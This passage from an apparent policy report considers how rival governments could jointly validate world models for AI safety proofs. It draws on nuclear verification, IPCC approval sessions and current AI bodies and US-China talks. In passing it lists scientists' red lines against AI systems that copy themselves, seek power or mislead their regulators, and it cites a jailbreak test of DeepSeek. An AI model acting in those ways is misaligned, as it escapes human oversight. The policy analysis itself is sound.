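The owner of the plutonium must be sure that the machine leaks no secrets, and the inspectors must be sure that it has no hidden switch that turns the light green. Engineers therefore favoured simple parts that both sides could examine. Inspectors could choose at random between identical machines and test them on unclassified plutonium with known properties.

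The technology worked. In 2000 American scientists showed a Russian delegation a similar system measuring a component of an American nuclear weapon, and in 2009 Russian scientists demonstrated a device of their own. By 2002 the three parties had drafted a model agreement and declared their task complete. But neither government signed such an agreement, mostly because both had lost interest.

For an AI safety proof, A could put its secret hazards into a sealed part of the world model, on a computer that neither side could open alone. B would load its AI system into that computer, which would display the bound or, better, only whether the system passed. Certificates that hide some of the data a proof relies on might replace part of the sealed hardware.

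Even a yes-or-no answer reveals something. Suppose the sealed part contains one secret chemical and B has a million candidates. B could submit a system that would design half of them and refuse the rest. If the system failed, the secret chemical would be in the half it was willing to design. Since $2^{20}$ is just over a million, B could identify the chemical with about 20 such submissions. The governments would have to ration the tests. With a limit of five a year, B would still have about 31,000 candidates after the first year, but rationing would be awkward for companies that release new models every few weeks.

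B would also need to know that the secret hazards were real. A could fill the sealed part with harmless chemicals that B's drug companies need, which would make B's systems always fail. Publishing a hash of the contents at the start would stop A from adding entries later to block a particular system, but it would not show that the original entries were real hazards. Testing the machine on well-known poisons would prove only that it recognises those poisons.

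Two governments could still follow the procedure of the Trilateral Initiative, which was to agree on the questions, the thresholds and the design of the measuring device before measuring anything secret. But the Americans and Russians were hiding facts about particular objects. Both knew how plutonium behaves, so either could test the device on an ordinary sample. A government that keeps a hazard secret is hiding part of the world model itself, and its rival has no ordinary sample on which to test the device.

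## Line-by-line government approval at the climate panel

Rival governments also fight over public science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies founded in 1988, assesses published research in very long reports but does no research of its own. Governments with opposing interests, such as Saudi Arabia and small island states, then agree on every sentence of a summary. The IPCC probably has more practice than any other body at getting rivals to endorse the same science. But the governments mostly approve prose, and a safety proof needs a mathematical model.

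### From an outline to an approved summary

The IPCC (2013) describes the procedure in an appendix to its principles. Experts first draft an outline at a scoping meeting. The panel, which is open to every member of the UN or the World Meteorological Organization, then decides on the outline, schedule and budget. Governments start bargaining at this stage. According to *Governmental approval*, a scholarly chapter on the process, some have opposed terms such as "fossil fuel", partly because oil producers wanted to divert attention from the main causes of climate change.

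Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and a bureau of experts elected by the governments selects from the nominees. A government can nominate its own scientists but can't choose its rival's. The authors write a first draft, which other experts normally review for eight weeks. Experts and governments then have at least eight weeks to review a second draft, and each government sends a single set of comments. The panel later publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies.

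At the final session, governments "approve" the Summary for Policymakers line by line. They "accept" the chapters as a whole, which means they consider them comprehensive, objective and balanced but have not discussed each line.

Any government's delegates may object to a sentence or suggest another. The authors explain the science and propose new wording on the spot. Under its principles, last amended in 2013 (IPCC, 2013), the panel must use "all best endeavours to reach consensus". If it fails, it must explain the differing views and, if a government asks, record them. Scientific disagreements go in the report, and disagreements about policy or procedure go in the record of the session. Governments can also delete the passage they disagree about, as they did in the most famous dispute.

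In practice, consensus means that nobody still in the room objects. The February 2025 session in Hangzhou ended more than 30 hours late, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025* (2025). When the next session finished on time, the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) welcomed that no delegation had been shut out of decisions, presumably because small delegations often have to leave before late sessions end.

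The authors' power comes from a rule that the summary must be consistent with the chapters. The rule lets them block false sentences, but they can't stop governments from removing true ones. In the Associated Press' *UN climate report balances science and politics* (2014), Chris Field, who co-chaired one of the panel's working groups, said that scientists have a two-way valve and can move findings into or out of the summary, while governments have a one-way valve and can only move them out.

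Field's comparison is slightly too simple, because governments can get a sentence added if the authors agree that the evidence supports it. Governments can also influence the chapters indirectly, since authors may change them to match a summary that governments have approved.

### Berlin, April 2014

In April 2014, delegates from 107 governments met in Berlin to approve the summary of a report on mitigation, or limiting climate change by cutting emissions. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014) gives a detailed account. The draft sorted countries into the World Bank's four income groups: low, lower-middle, upper-middle and high. Its figures showed how much each group emitted and how fast those emissions were growing.

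The pattern of emissions was awkward for almost everyone. In *IPCC authors discuss how science meets politics*, Pidcock (2014) explains that industrialised countries had contributed most to emissions since the industrial revolution, but that their emissions had begun to level off. Emissions from upper-middle-income countries, including China and Brazil, were growing rapidly. Governments were preparing to negotiate a new climate agreement in Paris the following year, and anyone who wanted China to promise more could have quoted these figures.

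The authors defended the groups on scientific grounds. They said that income was the best single predictor of emissions they had examined, that researchers used it widely, and that four groups kept similar countries together. Several developing countries objected that income left out history and national circumstances, and that grouping countries by their income in a single year biased the results. Some said that "science has been manipulated for political purposes". They suggested other divisions, such as developed and developing countries, or five regions. The authors replied that these would hide the poorest countries, whose emissions were still low.

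The objection about dates had some merit, since a country that had only recently become richer would have its earlier emissions counted with its new group. But every alternative also favoured somebody. As with the counting rules for bombers, the choice of categories could help one side even if all the numbers were right.

A smaller group argued over this for three days. On the last day, the authors offered to keep four similar groups but use the word "income" only in a footnote on methods. Several countries refused. On Friday evening Ottmar Edenhofer, a co-chair of the working group, told the full session that there was no consensus, and the governments agreed to delete every figure that used the income groups, along with one that used regions. The chapters and a longer technical summary kept the material.

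Delegates also rewrote a number of sentences:

| Draft | Approved text |
|---|---|
| 80 percent of the growth in emissions from 2000 to 2010 came from burning fossil fuels | Fossil fuels and industrial processes contributed about 78 percent of the increase from 1970 to 2010, and a similar share from 2000 to 2010 |
| More than half of all carbon dioxide since 1750, about 1,100 of 2,000 billion tonnes, came from the last 40 years | About half came from the last 40 years |
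| About 75 percent of the growth from 2000 to 2010 came from energy supply and industry | Energy supply 47 percent, industry 30, transport 11 and buildings 3 |

Saudi Arabia wanted the first sentence to start in 1970 and to leave out the words "fossil fuels". It got the longer period, but "fossil fuels" stayed and the number hardly changed. China disputed the second sentence because the draft gave it "high confidence" although emissions from forests and land use are very uncertain. An author answered that the confidence applied to the share, not the tonnages, and the governments then removed the tonnages. The third sentence became more precise, and most of the damage the session did came from deletions.

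### A summary for or by policymakers

Belgium reminded the Berlin session that it was writing a summary "for, not by, policymakers". Several authors thought the result was a summary by policymakers. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had coordinated a chapter, complained that governments had rejected any text they considered inconsistent with their negotiating positions.

In July the journal *Science* published three responses from contributors to the report, which Pidcock summarises. David Victor, Reyer Gerlagh and Giovanni Baiocchi objected that a few countries could block findings that many scientists had spent years checking. Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha thought the panel should face the political implications of how it presents data. They wanted to keep government approval because that approval distinguishes the panel's work from other technical reports. Edenhofer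 and Jan Minx compared scientists to mapmakers and policymakers to navigators. In the Potsdam Institute's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments* (2014), Edenhofer denied that governments had taken over the summary and said the real difficulty was that facts and values become entangled.

Dubash and colleagues seem to have the better diagnosis. Even a mapmaker has to decide whether to colour countries by income or by region, and the whole dispute in Berlin was about that choice. Victor and colleagues are right, however, that readers of the summary lost the information under every grouping because governments couldn't agree on one.

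*A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) compares the draft sent to governments with the approved text for all eight summaries from the assessments of 2007 and 2013–14. Every summary grew, by 17 to 53 percent. The Berlin summary grew by 27 percent even though it lost three whole figures and ten panels. Governments and authors deleted about one word from it for every three they added, the second-highest ratio of the eight. Its section on international cooperation shrank from 677 words to 233.

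Mach and colleagues sorted by purpose all 886 revisions to the 2014 summary on the impacts of climate change. Authors made 598 of them before the session, after reading governments' written comments, mostly to improve clarity, scientific rigour and explanation. The 288 changes made during the session put more weight on policy relevance and completeness.

These results count against the idea that governments mainly water summaries down, but the method has limits. None of the eleven categories covers a government protecting its interests, so a change made for that reason would appear as "balance" or "policy relevance". Word counts also miss small changes that matter, such as the lost tonnages. Field, one of the study's four authors, had co-chaired the group whose summary they coded.

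### Can a government disown what it approved?

Supporters of the procedure argue that a government can't easily reject findings that its own delegates approved. *What is the IPCC's assessment style and what shaped it?* points out that the panel's reports helped to underpin the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement. Governments have also approved findings that some of them disliked. In 2013 China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed a passage on the carbon budget, the total amount of carbon dioxide that people can emit before warming passes a given level. *Changing climate change*, a study of this episode, describes how the chapter's authors heard about the resistance in advance and prepared the text for it sentence by sentence. Governments approved the passage, reportedly after all the others.

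Approval has not always bound governments. In October 2018 they approved the summary of a report on the effects of 1.5 °C of warming. Two months later, at the UN climate conference in Katowice, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" the report and would only take note of it. Approval by officials also does not mean that politicians know what a report contains. *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency* found that British members of Parliament thought the world had more time to stop the growth in emissions than the panel had concluded.

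US officials stayed away from the Hangzhou session, and in January 2026 President Trump ordered the country's withdrawal from the panel. American scientists can still take part, and an academic alliance described in AGU's *Call for Experts for Upcoming IPCC Work* handles nominations for the seventh assessment, the current round of reports. But if the US government sends no delegates, it doesn't approve the text, so the best argument for line-by-line approval no longer applies to one of the largest emitters.

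The governments that stayed have been unable to agree on when to publish that assessment. They failed for the sixth time in a row in Addis Ababa in October 2026, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). Many countries want all three main reports published before the "global stocktake", a review of progress under the Paris Agreement, ends at a conference in late 2028. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia are among those that want the reports on impacts and mitigation later.

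*Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) gives the argument for waiting, which is that authors started work only after their selection in August 2025, so a 2028 deadline would leave them less than three years, and that countries shouldn't reorganise science around a political calendar. Four schedules remained at the end of the session, two of which would deliver everything in 2028. But the technical part of the stocktake is due to finish in June 2028, and under all four schedules only the physical science report would be ready by then, so the faster schedules would help the political conference more than the technical review.

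The panel reconvened online in December and agreed on a budget for 2027, but put off the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Its chair, Jim Skea, had warned that publishing everything by the end of 2028 would require a decision before the end of 2026. The countries that wanted a later date may therefore have got it without persuading the others. The panel's principles arguably allow a vote, since the World Meteorological Organization's rules apply to procedural questions when consensus fails, but the panel has kept looking for consensus.

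### Approving a number

Delegates can soften a sentence until everyone accepts it, but they can't do this with a parameter. The Berlin summary adds up different gases by converting each into the amount of carbon dioxide that would have the same warming effect over 100 years. It counts a tonne of methane as 21 tonnes of carbon dioxide, but over 20 years the figure would be 56. Brazil, whose many cattle emit a lot of methane, wanted a warning that no single conversion can compare all the consequences of different emissions. The governments settled on a footnote saying that all such measures "have limitations and uncertainties", and the summary's totals still used 21.

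Two governments negotiating a world model could make the same kind of compromise by mistake. They could agree that a DNA-screening model "is rarely wrong" when one government means wrong once in 10,000 orders and the other means once in 1,000. The verifier requires a number, so whoever entered it would be settling a disagreement between the governments.

The panel has a more disciplined vocabulary for uncertainty. Authors rate their confidence in a finding from very low to very high, based on the strength and agreement of the evidence. Where they can, they also give a likelihood, using terms with numerical definitions. "Very likely" means a probability of at least 90 percent, "likely" at least 66 percent, and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1 percent. This stops two governments from reading the same word differently, but the scale is far too coarse for a safety proof. A catastrophe with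 a probability of 1 in 200 and one with a probability of 1 in a million are both "exceptionally unlikely", but only the second would meet a limit of 1 in 10,000.

Governments have also approved ranges, such as the 2013 finding that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would likely warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5 °C in the long run. The finding included no best estimate because the evidence pointed to different values. A range suits a summary because a government that fears high costs can quote the low end, while an island state can quote the high end.

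A safety proof usually depends only on the pessimistic end of a range, so the more optimistic government would probably refuse the range or demand a higher limit in return.

### Many models instead of one

Research centres in the United States, China, Russia, Europe and elsewhere run the same experiments on their own climate models and publish the results, and the panel never asks governments to choose one model. This would suit rivals, since each could keep a model it trusted. For AI, a treaty could require a system to pass under every government's world model, which has much the same effect as the convex hull described earlier.

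Models can agree and still be wrong. For the highest-emission scenario in the 2013 report, 90 percent of the model results lay between 2.6 and 4.8 °C of warming by the end of the century. The report called this range only "likely", lowering the probability from 90 percent to at least 66 percent, to allow for uncertainties that the models didn't capture. By the 2021 report, some newer models were warming faster than the evidence supported. Across the models, doubling carbon dioxide caused 1.8 to 5.6 °C of warming, and the report used past temperatures and other evidence to narrow the likely range to 2.5 to 4.0 °C.

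Modelers of AI risks have no comparable record for correcting their models, and they can't learn much from a few dozen models about an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000.

### Approving a method or a piece of code

The panel also writes guidelines for calculating national emissions. In the simplest case, a country multiplies the amount of an activity, such as the number of cattle it has, by an emission factor, such as the methane from one animal. Governments accept the method, and each then fills in its own data. Rival governments could likewise approve a procedure for estimating an error rate without agreeing on what the rate is.

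Politics enters even when governments are agreeing on a method, because they can see which activities will earn credit. In October 2025 they agreed on a planned methods report about removing carbon dioxide only after adding an expert meeting on removal by the ocean. The guidelines also leave much to judgement. *Refining national greenhouse gas inventories* criticises the panel for still relying on experts to combine the evidence, as it has since 1996, instead of using a structured statistical procedure. Two honest teams could therefore arrive at different default values.

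The panel has much looser rules for software. Programs and databases that help countries apply the guidelines are "supporting material". Governments neither accept nor approve this material, and it must carry a notice that it has not gone through formal review. This is reasonable when the written method is authoritative and the program only does the arithmetic, but in a safety proof the code is the world model, so an error in the code changes what the proof means.

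Governments couldn't realistically approve that code the way they approve a summary. The summaries of 2013–14 averaged about 10,500 words, and the Berlin session took six days. At that pace, a specification of 10,000 lines with ten words or symbols each would need nine or ten sessions of the same length. Delegates also couldn't judge a line in isolation, since a harmless-looking definition may change the result of another definition thousands of lines away.

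The carbon budget is a better precedent. In 2013 governments approved three budgets for keeping warming below 2 °C, not counting the effect of other gases. The world could emit 1,570 billion tonnes of carbon in total for a chance of more than 33 percent, 1,210 billion for more than 50 percent, and 1,000 billion for more than 66 percent. The governments did not have to choose which chance was acceptable. Negotiators on AI could similarly approve a table of bounds under different assumptions and leave the limit for a separate negotiation.

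For an AI safety proof, governments could copy the panel's division between accepting and approving. They would accept the full world model after a technical review and approve line by line only the assumptions that affect the bound most. The modelers could refuse any wording that contradicted the code. When governments deleted the income groups at the Berlin session, readers of the summary learned less, but the facts remained in the chapters. They could not settle a dispute over a hazard in the same way, because the proof would no longer cover a hazard deleted from the world model.

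## Scientific bodies on AI that include rival governments

AI has no equivalent of the climate panel's approval sessions. At the end of 2026, it has two international scientific reports, a network of government testing institutes, some unofficial dialogues among scientists, and official talks between the United States and China. Both governments currently support only the official talks, and nobody in any of these efforts is writing a world model.

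### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, without a vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that the same resolution set up a conference on AI governance, which all 193 member states can attend. The panel writes an annual report that must "synthesize and analyse existing research" on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The panel may not prescribe policy, and its mandate excludes military uses, so two governments worried about each other's military AI would need a different body to assess it.

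The Secretary-General, António Guterres, chose 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* notes that they serve in a personal capacity for three years. No more than two may have the same nationality. The United States and China develop nearly all of the leading models, but together they can fill at most four seats. That is fair for a body that answers to the whole world, but it would be a poor way to staff a team whose job was to model those systems.

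When Guterres's list came before the General Assembly in February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the Americans. Two countries abstained and 72 didn't vote. An American diplomat called the panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate, Newsday reports, while China, Russia and most American allies voted in favour. Uruguay, speaking for a bloc of developing countries and China, regretted the call for a vote, according to the United Nations. China's foreign ministry has since said that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). The Americans objected to the UN's authority more than to the panel's science, and two American researchers joined the panel.

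The panel published its first report, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), in July. All 40 members co-wrote it, according to Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026). Its main warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. The United Nations (2026) calls it the first global, independent scientific assessment of AI in its press release, but this overstates its novelty, since another international report had already come out twice. The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

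### The International AI Safety Report

The earlier report began at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, which both the United States and China attended. The governments there asked for a shared summary of the science, and Yoshua Bengio, who now also sits on the UN panel, became the report's chair. Britain's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat.

Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) each nominated one person to an advisory panel for the second edition, published in February 2026. The Australian Government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) names Liming Zhu, a research director at the national science agency, as Australia's nominee. Nominees comment on drafts but don't approve the text. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) states that the independent experts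 who wrote it "had full discretion" over its content.

This rule prevents governments from deleting figures they dislike, as they did with the climate panel in Berlin. It also lets a government back the report without committing itself to any particular sentence in it. China backed the 2026 edition. The United States backed the first edition but declined to back the second, as Bengio confirmed.

The International AI Safety Report describes disagreements among experts without resolving them. Its first edition, from January 2025, reports that some experts consider it implausible that people will lose control of AI, some think it likely, and others think it has a modest probability but deserves attention because it would be so serious. This summary is useful to a minister who wants to know the state of the debate, but a verifier could do very little with it. If the governments turned those opinions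 into a credal set, its probabilities for loss of control would run from almost zero to more than half, and no system would pass verification.

### A red line and its missing numbers

Chinese and Western scientists have gone further in private meetings than their governments have in public. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell with Chinese colleagues such as Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner. In Beijing in March 2024 the participants agreed on five red lines:

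- No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.
- None should take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence.
- None should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction.
- None should be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks autonomously.
- None should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross the other four lines.

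The participants knew these sentences were not precise enough to enforce. The Beijing statement called for methods to make them operational. At a later meeting in Shanghai, in July 2025, participants called for red lines that others can verify and for an international body to standardise the tests.

The line on cyberattacks looks like one of the easier ones to formalise. It says no system should be able to "autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm". One possible version is

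$$\max_{u \in U}\;\max_{P \in m(u)} P\big(L_h(u) \ge \ell\big) \le p$$

Here $U$ is the set of ways people might use the system, including the tools they connect it to and any further training they give it. For each use $u$, the world model $m$ returns a credal set. $L_h(u)$ is the damage over a year from attacks in which people make at most $h$ decisions, $\ell$ is the level of damage that counts as serious, and $p$ is the limit.

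The scientists' sentence specifies none of these values. If a person approves the target and the AI does everything else, the attack counts as autonomous, and the line applies, with $h = 1$ but not with $h = 0$. A threshold of $1 million would cover an attack on a small company, whereas one of $1 billion would exclude most past cyberattacks. The words "no AI system" suggest a limit of zero, but hardly any system could meet that, because even a program that types at random has some tiny chance of producing a working attack. To apply "equivalent harm", someone also has to decide how many dollars of damage a hospital closure equals.

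The world model is harder still, because damage depends on the target's defences as well as on the attacker. A system could cross the line when a bank falls behind on its security updates and no longer be over it when the bank catches up. To calculate the damage properly, each government would have to tell the other how vulnerable its networks are. The scientists could agree on the sentence partly because it didn't require them to discuss this.

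Other unofficial talks have focused on national security. In an interview in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, who has taken part in one of them for seven years, describes shared concerns about AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological risks. Participants in such talks can explore positions that officials can't yet take, but can't commit their governments to anything.

### Government laboratories testing the same model

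Ten governments and blocs founded a network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. China and Russia are not members, though China set up its own counterpart to the institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in early 2025.

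The members have run joint exercises in which several laboratories test the same model. The first was a pilot that tested Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, on academic knowledge, made-up answers and performance in different languages. In the second, laboratories tested two models with more than 6,000 prompts in ten languages, including Mandarin and Farsi. The strength of the models' safeguards varied by language. The laboratories also compared the AI judge that marked the answers with human markers, and found that its reliability varied by language too. The third exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyberattacks. It focused mainly on testing methods, such as how a laboratory's choice of settings and number of attempts affects the result.

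The number of attempts alone can change the verdict. Suppose a model breaks into a test network in 5 percent of independent attempts. The chance that it succeeds at least once in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - 0.95^k$$

A laboratory will report a success rate of 5 percent if it allows one attempt, about 40 percent if it allows ten, and more than 99 percent if it allows 100. All three results are correct measurements of the same model. Whether the model is "able" to carry out the attack, in the wording of the red line, depends on the number of attempts allowed, which the red line doesn't specify.

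These exercises are the closest AI has come to joint validation, and the institutes deserve credit for examining procedure before comparing results. But the exercises validate only measurements of an AI system's behaviour. A world model also has to predict the effects of that behaviour, and the institutes have not tried to agree on those predictions.

Because China is absent, the Americans test Chinese models on their own. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that, under a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. The Commerce Secretary presented the evaluation as evidence that American AI dominates. The numbers may well be right, but China has little reason to accept them because it had no part in the test.

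### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

U.S. and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI, and that November President Biden and President Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The talks then lapsed. They resumed after President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, when he and Xi agreed to a dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

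The United States went into the September talks with China wanting to discuss cooperation on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026). The talks produced a proposal for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, describe the proposal as progress despite mistrust and accusations that AI technology had been stolen.

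Trump and Xi endorsed the idea in Washington later that month. Each government published its own account:

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Alert channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

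*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, both sides had agreed to use "super intelligence," Trump's preferred term for AI. The Chinese list in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) never uses the term. The difference is harmless as long as everybody knows that "super intelligence" means AI, but it would cause problems in a specification. Most researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far beyond human ability, and a rule for those would not cover today's systems.

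The alert channel is also undefined. Berkowitz points out that nobody has said which incidents are serious enough to report or what a report should contain. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that public statements don't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

Scott Bessent, the American Treasury Secretary, who leads the talks for Washington, made the most technical proposal. On 10 November he said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). That could develop into joint validation, although it commits neither side to using the other's practices. It isn't clear whether the exchange planned for November took place separately from the leaders'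 next meeting.

After that meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military uses of AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in three ways, and they amount to three different rules:

| Bessent's wording | AI chooses the target of a small drone strike | AI redirects a large operation that a general launched |
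|---|---|---|
| Humans involved in "any military decisions" | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| AI not "autonomous for major military actions" | Allowed | Forbidden |
| No major operation "launched without a human being involved" | Allowed | Allowed |

There is no more precise text than Bessent's televised remarks, though it would be unfair to read them as a treaty. In the Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi calls for coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to stay under human control, but does not mention military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. Trump also used the Shenzhen summit to oppose global regulation of AI, according to *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China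 Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026). He and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### Could any of them write or validate a world model?

| | Assesses evidence | Sets limits | Tests systems | Maintains a world model | American government | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel | Yes | No | No | No | Opposed | In favour |
| International AI Safety Report | Yes | No | No | No | Declined to back the 2026 edition | Backed it |
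| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Informally | Proposes red lines | No | No | Not a party | Not a party |
| Network of institutes | On testing methods | No | Yes | No | Founding member | Absent |
| American-Chinese talks | Exchange of views | One loose principle | No | No | Party | Party |

The best argument for building on these bodies comes from the Group of Scientific Experts, whose seismologists worked on exchanging data for 20 years before governments signed a complete nuclear test ban. Scientists working on AI have more to start from. Two scientific reports give governments a common account of the risks, the institutes have learned how easily test results diverge, and Washington and Beijing have at least said they will talk about testing. The talks also serve each side's own interests. Former American officials argue that they give Washington insight into China's advances and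 vulnerabilities (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*), and Beijing can presumably learn as much about America.

A joint task could be small. American and Chinese testers could run the same open-weight model against the same simulated computer network, each in their own laboratory, and then try to explain every difference in their results. Neither side would have to reveal a secret model or a real vulnerability. If they succeeded, they could then model how an attack spreads through that network, which would give them a small shared world model with a known error rate.

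The incident channel could help too, but only if it carried more data than anyone has proposed to send. Three failures in 30,000 uses of a system give an error rate of 1 in 10,000, while three in 3 million give 1 in a million. A government that hears about the failures but not the number of uses can't tell which rate is right.

Sceptics can reply that all these bodies work because so little depends on them. Governments let the Safety Report's writers decide what it says because governments are free to ignore it. If a sentence in the report could keep a country's best AI system off the market, its government would want to be able to change that sentence, and the writers would lose the discretion that makes the report worth reading. The UN panel's members also speak only for themselves. They summarise published research once a year, while companies release new models every few weeks and keep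 much of the relevant evidence private.

The official talks have the authority that the scientists lack, but disputes over other issues can disrupt them. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first exchange took place as part of trade negotiations, alongside discussion of tariffs. In July 2024 China suspended talks on nuclear arms control because the United States had sold weapons to Taiwan. Technical work on a world model would take years, and a dispute over soybeans or chips could stop it at any time.

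The sceptics are right about the existing bodies. Making either scientific report longer or more precise would not turn it into a world model, because its authors were chosen to summarise knowledge and its sponsors never agreed to be bound. The testing network is the better foundation, but its most important missing member is China. Washington is unlikely to invite China soon, so the exchange on testing that Bessent described is probably the more realistic place to start.

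For an AI safety proof, two governments could adopt the institutes' practice of testing the same system separately and settling differences in method before they argue about the result, but not the Safety Report's rule that independent experts make the final decisions. A government may tolerate that rule for a report it can ignore, but it is very unlikely to let experts it doesn't control decide which of its rival's systems it must accept as safe.
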